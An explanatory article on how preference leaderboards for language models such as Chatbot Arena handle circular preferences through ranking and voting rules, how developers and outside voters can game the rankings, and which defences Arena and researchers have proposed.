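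Inconsistencies of that size can still move a model up or down a list that uses one fixed opponent. The researchers ranked the 20 models against each of the 20 baselines, and only a fifth of the models held the same place in every list. Some of those changes in rank must come from models that were nearly tied. With a correction for length, comparing all pairs and fitting Bradley–Terry raised Kendall's tau with Chatbot Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, or about four fewer pairs in the wrong order out of 190.

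Liu, Chen and Yan (2026) report a higher figure in *Close and Sort*. They divided 63 systems from Arena-Hard into groups of seven with similar ability and built 3,600 tables of results, each with one judge and five questions. At least one circle appeared in 35% of the tables. Chance alone could account for this, because the average table would contain 2.4 circles if seven equally good systems were ranked at random on each of five questions. The judges scored each answer separately, so a single question could not produce a circle. These circles come from combining results across questions, as in the Condorcet paradox.

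Language models' own choices differ from votes about language models, but they are relevant to how a model behaves as a judge. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open models to choose between pairs of jokes, people in a driverless-car dilemma, cities (by population) and isotopes (by half-life). In the dilemma, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

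Violations of strong transitivity were larger than a single noisy ordering would produce in nearly every combination of model and task. They persisted when the prompt wording and the order of the options stayed fixed. A mixture of several internally consistent orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. The mixture seemed to reflect competing values in some cases and confusion about particular facts in others. DeepSeek-R1 14B, for instance, placed Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in the main one. If a judge switches between orderings, repeating the same question will give a more precise measurement of the circle but won't remove it.

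### Telling a circle from noise

The usual way to measure circularity is to count circles of three. *Transitivity in Inhomogeneous Random Tournaments* (2026) notes that when all pairs have met, every longer circle contains a circle of three. Longer circles therefore need no separate count. Suppose A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A. If C beats A, then A, B and C form a circle of three, and if A beats C, then A, C and D form one.

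The coefficient of consistency turns the count into a score. For *n* items, with $s_i$ the number of opponents that *i* beats,

$$\zeta = 1 - \frac{T}{T_{\max}} \qquad T = \binom{n}{3} - \sum_i \binom{s_i}{2}$$

where *T* is the number of circular triples and $T_{\max}$ the largest number possible. A score of 1 means no circles. With many items $T_{\max}$ is about a quarter of all triples, which is also the share that coin flips produce, so a judge who guesses scores close to 0.

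In *Can LLMs Rank?*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2026) used this score on Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models that prioritised homeless households and emergency patients. As they added items, ζ rose in simulated Bradley–Terry data, where every circle is noise, but levelled off with the real cases. This suggests, though not conclusively, that some of the models' circles were systematic. Noise alone also gives a level score if the added items are no more spread out than the old ones.

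A high ζ doesn't make a ranking trustworthy either. A judge that picks a random order and sticks to it for one run will score a perfect 1, then produce a different ranking in the next run. In the triage tests, Llama was always the most consistent within a run, while Qwen's rankings were the most repeatable between runs. Pokharel and colleagues recommend checking both consistency and repeatability.

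Traditional tests assume transitivity and look for evidence against it. *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* (Singh and Davidov, 2026) offers more powerful tests of this kind and reports substantial, previously unrecognised circularity in real data. But such a test may find no circle only because there were too few duels. *A Likelihood-Ratio Test for Verifying Weak Stochastic Transitivity* (Toyoda, 2026) therefore starts from the assumption that transitivity fails, so that rejecting this assumption is evidence for transitivity.

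Suppose that A beats B, B beats C and A beats C, each in 60% of *n* duels. The easiest way to turn this into a circle is to reverse the result between A and C. The test statistic measures how strongly the data oppose that reversal:

$$2n\,(0.6 \ln 1.2 + 0.4 \ln 0.8) \approx 0.040\,n$$

For a 5% error rate, the test statistic has to exceed 4.23, which takes about 105 duels per pair. If the win rates were 51%, it would take about 10,600. The threshold doesn't depend on the number of models, but the test uses the least certain triple, so one cluster of near-ties can leave a whole leaderboard unconfirmed. Toyoda also assumes the same number of duels for every pair, which a public site rarely has.

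Evaluators who use a language-model judge can also filter its verdicts before ranking. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* rewords each prompt several times, looks for circles and contradictory ties among the verdicts, and drops the inconsistent patterns. This is sensible if the circles are errors, but if they reflect real differences between kinds of prompt, the filter will discard valid evidence and make the leaderboard look more orderly than it should.

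### Splitting results into a ranking and a remainder

Instead of discarding circles, an evaluator can measure them. Hodge decomposition, which Jiang, Lim and colleagues (2008) applied to rankings in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory*, separates the log-odds of every pair into a part that strengths can explain and a part that runs in circles. When all *m* models have met, the strengths are simple averages:

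$$M_{ij} = (s_i - s_j) + c_{ij} \qquad s_i = \frac{1}{m} \sum_j M_{ij}$$

Here $M_{ij}$ is the log-odds that *i* beats *j*, and $c_{ij}$ is whatever the strengths leave over. Suppose that the log-odds are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 0.5 for A over C, or win rates of 73%, 73% and 62%. The strengths come out as 0.5, 0 and −0.5:

| | Log-odds | Ranking part | Circular part |
|---|---|---|---|
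| A over B | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| B over C | 1.0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| A over C | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The circular part favours A over B, B over C and C over A by the same amount. Its squares add up to 0.75, a third of the total of 2.25. This share is called the cyclicity ratio. It can be well above zero even when, as here, every majority fits one order. In the 60% circle the ratio is 1, since the ranking part is zero. Jiang and colleagues proposed the ratio as a check on whether a global ranking is valid. Their best ranking of six films had a ratio of 0.30.

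On a large leaderboard, the circular part is hard to estimate because it has far more free parameters than the ranking part: 90,525 against 426 for the 427 models on Arena's text list. Okahara, Nakagawa and Sugasawa (2026), in *The Covariate-Assisted Bayesian Intransitive Bradley–Terry Model via Combinatorial Hodge Theory*, pull the circular parameters towards zero unless the data clearly support them. Their method also gives the probability that the competitors satisfy weak or strong transitivity, and can sort them into blocks when a full ranking isn't justified. They tested it on dominance contests between animals. It seems well suited to a leaderboard with a few dozen models and many votes per pair, though its results are less convenient than one number per model.

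### Borda, Copeland and Kemeny

If a site must publish a single order anyway, it needs a rule for breaking circles, and elections have the same problem. Suppose that A beats B 60–40, B beats C 70–30 and C beats A 55–45. Three well-known voting rules give three different answers:

| Rule | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda | Average win rate: B 55%, A 52.5%, C 42.5% | B, A, C |
| Copeland | Opponents beaten by a majority: one each | Three-way tie |
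| Kemeny | Votes that agree with the whole order: 175 of 300 for A, B, C | A, B, C |

Borda uses the size of every margin, so it changes only gradually as votes come in. But it can rank B above A even though most voters preferred A. The order of A and B also depends on C. If the site retired C, A would lead B 60–40.

Copeland always puts a model first if that model beats every other one, but Borda doesn't always do so. In the earlier example with win rates of 51%, 51% and 90%, Copeland puts A first. But it treats a 51% majority like a 99% one, so a few votes in a close pair can change the order. It also often produces ties.

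Kemeny's method picks the order that contradicts the fewest votes. In a circle of three, that means overruling the narrowest majority, which here is C's win over A. The method gives only an order, with no measure of the distance between places, and its computing time grows steeply with the number of competitors. Liu, Chen and Yan needed 0.44 seconds to rank 18 competitors with an exact method whose running time roughly doubles with each added competitor. At that rate, 40 competitors would take about seven weeks.

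Their own method, CloseSort, is a shortcut. It gives each model two numbers, *x* and *y*, and sets the log-odds that *i* beats *j* to

$$x_i y_j - y_i x_j$$

If every *y* is 1, this reduces to the Bradley–Terry model, but otherwise it can describe circular preferences. To find the Kemeny order, one can draw each language model as an arrow with coordinates *x* and *y*, lay the arrows end to end, and add one more arrow that returns to the starting point. Sorting all the arrows by direction and starting just after the extra one gives the exact Kemeny order, provided that *x* and *y* fully describe the log-odds. In the Arena-Hard tables, they captured 89% of the squared log-odds.

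On the tables with a circle, CloseSort's shortfall from the true Kemeny optimum was 44% smaller than Borda's, and also smaller than Bradley–Terry's and Copeland's. Over all 3,600 tables, plain Copeland did very slightly better than CloseSort. The test measures distance from the Kemeny optimum, so it can't show which ranking users would find most helpful. The Borda rule in this comparison added up log-odds instead of win rates.

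### Why Bradley–Terry follows Borda when voters differ

When every pair of models is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks models by total wins. If voters have different tastes, those totals pool everyone's votes, so the ranking matches the order of the Borda scores. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2024), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the general result. A leaderboard that fits one strength per model therefore ranks them by Borda's rule, even if its designers didn't intend this.

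Pooling also hides who disagrees with whom. *Pluralistic Leaderboards* (Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues, 2026) describes two populations ranking six models, *a* to *f*. In the first, 60% of people rank them in alphabetical order and 40% in reverse order. In the second, ten equal groups each rank them in a different order. Every pair has the same majority in both populations, so Bradley–Terry returns the same ranking, from *a* down to *f*. In the second population, everyone's favourite is among the top three, but in the first, the top three are the models that 40% of people like least.

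One proposed alternative is local stability. A top-*k* list is locally stable unless more than 1/*k* of users prefer the same outside model to every model on the list. In the divided population, 40% of users prefer *f* to all of *a*, *b* and *c*. That is more than a third, so a top-three list of *a*, *b* and *c* is unstable. Moving *f* up to third place makes the list stable, but *f* then ranks above models that most people prefer to it.

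Haghtalab and colleagues report that Bradley–Terry rankings can fail this test in experiments derived from Arena data. Their algorithm finds lists that are stable to within a constant factor, which is about 16 in the proof and much smaller in practice. The algorithm needs the same person to judge multiple pairs, and the number of pairs grows roughly with *k*, whereas Arena can compute its ranking from people who each vote only once.

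### Tasks as voters

The same problem arises in benchmarks with several tasks, because each task ranks the models and the rankings have to be combined. *What Are the Best Systems?* (Colombo, Noiry and colleagues, 2022) proposes treating tasks as voters and looking for the Kemeny order, with Borda as a fast approximation. *Vote'n'Rank* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2023) offers eight voting rules. Both approaches avoid averaging scores in different units, such as an accuracy and an error count, but they discard the size of the differences within each task.

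*Soft Condorcet Optimization for Ranking of General Agents*, by Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2024), produces ratings instead of only an order. It adjusts the ratings to minimise a smoothed count of the comparisons that contradict them, which approximates Kemeny with much less computation. If one model beats all the others, it gets the highest rating, which Elo doesn't guarantee. However, gaps between these ratings don't convert into win rates as directly as gaps on the Elo scale.

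By Arrow's theorem, no rule for combining rankings of three or more candidates can always return a ranking, respect unanimous preferences, avoid making one voter a dictator, and order each pair without regard to the other candidates. Borda, Copeland and Kemeny all violate the last condition, so adding or removing a model can change the order of two others.

Zhang and Hardt (2024), in *Inherent Trade-Offs between Diversity and Stability in Multi-Task Benchmarks*, examined seven benchmarks that combine scores and eleven that combine rankings. The more the tasks differed in how they ranked the models, the more the final ranking shifted after changes that should have been irrelevant, such as adding another model to a benchmark that combines rankings. If all the tasks rank the models the same way, the benchmark is stable, but most of its tasks are redundant. The same trade-off probably applies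 to duels, because more varied prompts and voters will reveal more about the models but make them harder to put in one order.

### Ratings from a game

*Re-evaluating Open-ended Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Liu, Gemp and colleagues, 2025) treats evaluation as a three-player game, so the mix of opponents and prompts isn't fixed in advance. One player picks a prompt, and the other two, called the king and the rebel, each pick a model. The king's payoff is the judge's preference for its model's answer. The rebel's payoff is usually the opposite, but it gets the maximum penalty if it picks the same model as the king. The prompt player gets a higher payoff when the two answers differ clearly in quality.

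The method then computes an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own strategy. A model's rating is how much the king would gain or lose by switching to that model. The best models score zero, and the rest score below zero.

The effect on a circle is easier to see in a simpler game with two players and no prompts. In the 60–40, 70–30 and 55–45 example, the equilibrium picks A 57% of the time, C 29% and B 14%. Against this mix, each of the three models breaks even, so all get the same rating of zero. A fourth model that lost to all of them would score below zero, and adding it wouldn't change the other ratings, whereas under Borda it could reorder them. Liu, Gemp and colleagues designed their equilibrium so that adding copies of a model or a prompt doesn't change the ratings either.

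In their simulations, developers who tried to raise their Elo ratings kept improving whichever skill was most common in the prompts, while those who tried to raise their equilibrium ratings improved a wider range of skills. But equilibrium ratings don't reflect an average user's needs, because the prompt player may concentrate on unusual questions that separate the models well. Someone choosing an assistant for ordinary email would learn more from a plain win rate on that task. The calculation also needs a verdict for every pair of models on every prompt. Liu, Gemp and colleagues got these verdicts from Gemini 1.5 Pro, so the ratings inherit its biases, and the researchers warn against treating the ratings as an objective assessment of the models.

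## How can a preference leaderboard be gamed, and what prevents it?

Customers and investors follow preference leaderboards, so a high place is worth money. A developer can climb one without making a more useful model. It can test many versions and publish the one whose score benefited most from luck, enter several copies of the same model, or train for the tastes of the site's voters. Outsiders can also distort the ranking with dishonest votes or prompts that favor one model.

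### Publishing the best of many scores

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is an audit of Chatbot Arena led by Cohere, a company that enters its own models there. It uses data on 2 million duels, 243 models and 42 developers from January 2024 to April 2025. The researchers counted 27 unreleased Meta models and ten from Google under codenames on the main site in the first three months of 2025, shortly before Meta released Llama 4. Another 16 on the vision leaderboard brought Meta's total to 43. They found none from academic labs. These counts are estimates because the matching of codenames to developers was approximate.

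Developers could withdraw a version after seeing its score, and the score then stayed private. To see why this inflates ratings, suppose that a developer tests *N* equally good versions of true strength *s*, and that each measured score has a random error with standard deviation σ. The highest of the *N* scores is on average

$$E[\max(\hat{s}_1, \dots, \hat{s}_N)] = s + e_N\,\sigma$$

where $e_N$ is the average maximum of *N* draws from a standard bell curve. It is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten and 2.25 for fifty. With *n* votes per version, σ is about $347/\sqrt{n}$ Elo points, which gives these average gains from luck alone:

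| Versions tested | 1,000 votes each | 3,000 votes each | 10,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 points | 4 points | 2 points |
| 10 | 17 points | 10 points | 5 points |
| 27 | 22 points | 13 points | 7 points |
| 50 | 25 points | 14 points | 8 points |

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, close to the 14 in the table. The audit's simulation gave far larger gains, but its figures are inconsistent: one passage gives about 100 points from ten versions, and another gives about 50 points from twenty. LMArena objected that the researchers had chosen the spread of scores arbitrarily.

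Real versions also differ in quality, and LMArena argued that it is good to help developers find their best one. Suppose the true strengths of ten versions vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each version gets 1,000 votes. The winner's score is on average 23 points above a typical version's, but only about 10 of those points reflect greater strength. Cohere tested two versions of its Aya Vision 32B model on the live site. They scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine other models between them, though their margins of error overlapped slightly.

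Arena first replied that it publishes only the score of the model that a developer releases. The software developer Simon Willison objected that this doesn't address cherry-picking, because a developer can use the scores to choose which model to release. Arena's stronger argument was that the chosen model's lucky boost in score shrinks as new votes arrive. If the site pools 1,000 test votes with 2,000 new ones, a third of the boost remains. For the best of 27 versions, that is about 7 points, as much as the gap between first and second place on Arena's text list in November 2026. If the site ranks models on new votes alone, the boost disappears.

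The researchers also believed that only some developers knew they could test many versions. LMArena replied that it had published its testing rules in March 2024 and that any developer could use them, as far as capacity allowed. It said it had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere since January 2025, two to three times as many as for xAI or OpenAI. But even if the same rules apply to everyone, they favour companies that can afford to build dozens of versions.

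### Unequal data and silent removals

A developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the model receives on Arena, so more duels give it more data on what Arena's visitors ask. A single Google or OpenAI model took part in as many as 34% of a day's duels, while no model from Reka, a small startup, exceeded 3.3%. The audit estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models from many developers had together received 29.7%. Private testing added to the imbalance, as when Cohere ran three versions instead of one and its share of the prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

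LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. It also said the researchers had undercounted open models, which made up 40.9% of the total by its own statistics. The dispute is mostly about labels, because the audit counts models with downloadable weights separately from fully open-source ones. The fully open-source models received another 8.9%, which brings the two groups to 38.6% combined.

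The researchers also found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing in duels, while Arena's public code listed only 47 as retired. This had happened to about 88% of open-weight models, compared with 80% of closed ones. A retired model keeps a score based on old prompts while visitors' questions change. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, the final order of all four changed when one model was retired before the mix of tasks shifted. The researchers chose the simulation's win rates, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how often it does.

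### Training for the leaderboard

To test whether Arena's data helps a developer on Arena, the Cohere team trained a model with 7 billion parameters three times, each time with a different share of Arena data. They measured its win rate against Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, with a language model as judge, and its accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge:

| Arena data in the training mix | Win rate on Arena-Hard | Accuracy on MMLU |
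|---|---|---|
| None | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena pointed out that no people voted in this test. Arena-Hard usually ranks models much as Arena's voters do, but that might not hold for a model trained on the same kind of prompts. The flat MMLU scores don't show whether the model improved in general, because a multiple-choice test wouldn't detect better conversation. The experiment does show that Arena data helps a developer do well on Arena-style questions.

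Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, analyse such training as a game. Their theory covers benchmarks in general, with no voters or duels. Each developer *i* has a model of fixed underlying ability and chooses how much effort $e_i$ to spend on preparing it for the test. Its payoff is

$$U_i = R_{\text{rank}(i)} - c(e_i)$$

where *R* is the reward for the place it reaches and *c* is the cost of the effort. They prove that under current practice the game generally has no equilibrium, so the developers never settle on stable levels of effort.

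In a simplified case, two developers, A and B, compete for first place. B's model is slightly weaker, but a little extra training puts it ahead. A responds with more training, and they continue until another step would take B more effort than first place is worth. B then gives up, A cuts back because it no longer needs the extra effort, and B can again overtake A with a little extra training. The ranking at any moment therefore depends partly on where the developers are in this cycle.

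One remedy, tune-before-test, has the organiser train every model on the same small set of task data before the test. Further training on that task then improves a model so little that special preparation is hardly worth the effort. Under mild conditions, the game between developers provably has one equilibrium, in which nobody trains specially for the test and the ranking follows ability. In a case study, after 3,000 steps of shared training, a developer would have needed at least 384,668 more steps to change the ranking. The method is hard to apply to Arena because many developers don't release their weights and visitors' questions don't form one fixed task.

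A leaderboard can also influence what developers build even when nobody cheats. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) cites a finding that ranking by ordinary win rate can lead developers to build similar models, while some weighted win rates encourage them to specialise.

### Llama 4 Maverick

The best-known case of a model built for Arena's voters is Llama 4 Maverick, which Meta released in April 2025. It appeared in second place on Arena, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Willison noted in *Initial impressions of Llama 4* that the score of 1,417 belonged to an "experimental chat version", different from the model Meta had released for download.

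Arena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's duels. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers were consistently longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), Arena said that Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". Arena added the downloadable version to the leaderboard, where it ranked below older models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A social media post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* put it in 32nd place.

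heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that Arena's rules at the time didn't specifically forbid customised versions. Meta had labelled the entry "experimental", and it said that it was experimenting with many versions. But anyone who downloaded Maverick after seeing the ranking would have got a different model from the one that earned the score.

A fall of 30 places is probably too large for selection luck alone. New votes on the experimental version wouldn't have exposed the problem, because that version did win its duels. To prevent a repeat, a site has to check that the ranked model and the released model are the same.

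### Arena's rules in 2026

Arena's current policy requires a developer that wants a public score before a model's official release to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. If the two differ, Arena removes the model until it can test the released version. It also removes models that become unavailable within 30 days.

Arena still lets developers test several versions privately, "subject to our system's constraints", and states no maximum. It shares the results privately with the developers, along with conversation data from the tests. A developer can withdraw an unreleased model at any time, but once Arena starts testing a public model, it will publish the score.

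Since September 2025, Arena has marked a model's score as "preliminary" if it collected votes on the model before release. The tag stays until enough fresh votes arrive. In its reply to the audit, LMArena had proposed a similar label for developers that had tested more than ten versions in parallel, to be removed after 2,000 fresh votes. The adopted rule covers every model tested under a codename but has no stated vote threshold. Readers can see from the tag that selection luck may have raised the score, but that effect remains unless Arena also drops the earlier votes.

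The audit recommended five changes: publishing every tested version's score, capping private versions at about three per developer, retiring open and closed models at equal rates, sampling pairs to reduce uncertainty, and listing all retired models. Arena has clearly adopted the last, with a public list, and has moved towards more even sampling. It has not adopted the first two, which would do the most to prevent cherry-picking. After Arena replied to the audit, Singh, Nan and colleagues, who carried it out, still presented all four main findings at the NeurIPS conference in 2025.

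### Entering copies of the same model

Even if a site published every score, a developer could still gain by entering the same model several times under different names. Each copy gets a different random set of votes, and the developer benefits from whichever copy does best. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares the copies to lottery tickets. If ten developers each enter one equally good model, each has a 10% chance of coming first. If one of them enters ten copies, its chance rises to 10/19, or 53%.

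A copy also gives every other model a new opponent. Hays and colleagues prove that this second effect shrinks as votes accumulate, so with enough models and votes, an extra copy helps any model that has a real chance of winning but is not certain to win. Their proof assumes that voters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so the gain comes from sampling error alone.

They also simulated votes using Arena's published scores from 1 January 2026 as the true strengths. Some models gained seven or more places from a single copy. The largest gains were on the leaderboards for coding, expert prompts and long conversations, which had fewer than 30 votes per pair of models. Gains were much smaller on the main text list, and close to zero for the very best and very worst models. The models that gained most were in tight clusters, where a few extra points move a model up many places.

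Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each developer to rank its own models. The site then lowers each model's score to the lowest score among that model and those its developer ranked above it:

$$\check{s}_j = \min\{\hat{s}_k : k = j \text{ or the developer ranks } k \text{ above } j\}$$

Suppose a developer enters copies X and Y and ranks X first. If X scores 1,495 and Y scores 1,510, both get 1,495. If X scores 1,510 and Y scores 1,495, both keep their scores. Either way, the developer's best score is X's score, as it would be without Y. This works even when small changes disguise the copies, because the site doesn't need to know which entries are copies.

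In the simulations, this cut the average gain from copying to about zero and made the overall ranking more accurate, even when developers made some mistakes in ranking their own models. But developers may have reasons to rank dishonestly. For instance, one that hopes to lead the list of open models might rank its open model above a slightly better closed one, so that an unlucky score for the closed model can't pull the open one down. The method also assumes that all models enter at once. Otherwise, a developer could add copies one at a time, ranking each new copy above the last, until one scored high by chance.

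### Dishonest votes, chosen prompts and added models

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) measured how far manipulation could move each of 55 models in a public set of about 100,000 Arena votes. They tried adding dishonest votes, prompts of a kind that suits one model, and copies of another model whose presence helps the target. Adding copies works because Bradley–Terry rankings behave like Borda counts, in which the order of two candidates can depend on who else is running.

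| Manipulation | Largest rise | How widely it worked |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10,000 dishonest votes | 20 places | 23 models rose more than 10 places |
| Up to 10,000 chosen prompts | 15 places | Some models moved with only 500 |
| Ten added copies of another model | 15 places | Average best rise of 2.7 places |
| Added copies and chosen prompts together | 45 places | 9 models rose more than 10 places |

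The rise of 45 places in a list of 55 was exceptional, and it requires a site to accept ten near-identical entries. Raising a model two or three places through voting alone took fewer than 2,000 votes, or 2% of the total. Models just below a cluster of similar scores were again the easiest to move.

These tests used an old dataset, with models such as GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3. Fleisig and colleagues didn't try anything on a live site, for ethical reasons. The voting results also assume that the manipulators know which models they are judging and that no filter removes their votes.

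The effort needed to game a leaderboard grows roughly in proportion to its number of votes. A tenth of the votes on Arena's main text list in November 2026 would have been about 920,000, which is far harder to produce unnoticed than 10,000. This is a rough extrapolation, because the scaling tests only went up to twice the size of the original dataset. Specialised leaderboards with around 100,000 votes are much more exposed. Nearly tied models are also much more exposed, because a handful of votes can swap two of them.

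### Filters and verified accounts

Arena has long screened out bots, limited votes from each IP address and removed duplicate prompts. In September 2025 it added a filter that discards votes from users with statistically abnormal voting patterns. In January 2026 it began applying its other filters more consistently, including the one for conversations that reveal a model's identity. The rankings barely changed, which could mean that few votes were dishonest or that the filters miss the more careful manipulators.

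The am-ELO experiment described earlier gives some support to filtering, but it covered only people who had cast at least 50 votes. Fleisig and colleagues warn that dishonest voting is hard to detect when a group splits the dishonest votes among its members or mixes in honest ones. A strict filter could also exclude honest voters with unusual tastes.

They suggest requiring voters to log in with verified accounts, so that manipulation would need many cooperating people instead of one person with many identities. They also recommend limiting how many duels a visitor can view without voting. Neither idea has been tested live. Compulsory accounts would probably drive away some casual visitors, and fewer votes make a ranking less precise and easier to manipulate.

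### Grouping prompts

A site can limit the effect of prompts chosen to favor one model by sorting prompts into groups and fixing the weight of each group. Filters don't help much, because the votes on these prompts can be completely honest. Suppose a model wins 80% of duels in one language and 45% in all others, and that language normally accounts for 1% of prompts. Its overall win rate is 45.4%. If someone floods the site until the language makes up 10% of prompts, the rate rises to 48.5%, a gain of about 22 Elo points. Fixing the language's weight at 1% would keep the rate at 45.4%.

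Fleisig and colleagues suggest weighting the groups evenly, but a language with few users would count as much as English. Fixing each group's weight at its usual share avoids this, though someone has to update the weights as honest demand changes. Manipulators can also look for categories that the site hasn't defined. When the researchers grouped prompts by traits such as creativity and mathematics instead of language, deliberately chosen prompts still moved some models by up to 14 places. They also propose a version of Bradley–Terry in which each additional similar prompt has less influence, but describe it only in theory.

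### Limits on similar entries and harmonic weighting

The simplest defence against added models is to refuse to list many similar models at once. Arena decides which models it lists, so it can enforce this more easily than honest voting. The audit's suggested cap of three private versions would also limit cherry-picking. But a cap per developer can't stop several developers from releasing similar models, and a low cap could exclude distinct models.

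Fleisig and colleagues also tested a change to the ranking formula. They first rank the models by how many others each one beats, then give every win by the model in place *r* the weight

$$w_r = (1 - \beta) + \frac{\beta}{r}$$

With β = 0, the method is ordinary Bradley–Terry. As β increases, wins by low-ranked models count for less, so adding weak models has less effect on the order above them. This is called harmonic weighting, after the sequence 1, ½, ⅓ and so on. Nauru uses a similar system in its elections.

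| β | Largest rise from added models | Average best rise | Kendall's tau with the ordinary ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 places | 2.74 places | 1 |
| 0.25 | 14 places | 2.74 places | 0.993 |
| 0.50 | 10 places | 2.63 places | 0.974 |
| 0.75 | 8 places | 2.81 places | 0.946 |
| 1 | 12 places | 4.39 places | 0.852 |

Fleisig and colleagues prefer β = 0.75, which cuts the largest rise from 15 places to 8. The average rise doesn't fall, so the method prevents extreme cases but still lets most models make small gains. A value of 0.5 may be the better compromise, because it lowers both the largest and the average rise and changes the honest ranking less. They haven't yet tested the method against dishonest votes or chosen prompts.

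Harmonic weighting also makes scores harder to interpret. At β = 0.75, a win by the first-placed model counts as 1 and a win by the fiftieth as about 0.27. If the leader beats the fiftieth model in 80 duels out of 100, the weighted record is 80 to 5.3, or odds of fifteen to one instead of four to one. A site could rank models this way, but it would still need an ordinary fit to tell readers how often one model beats another.
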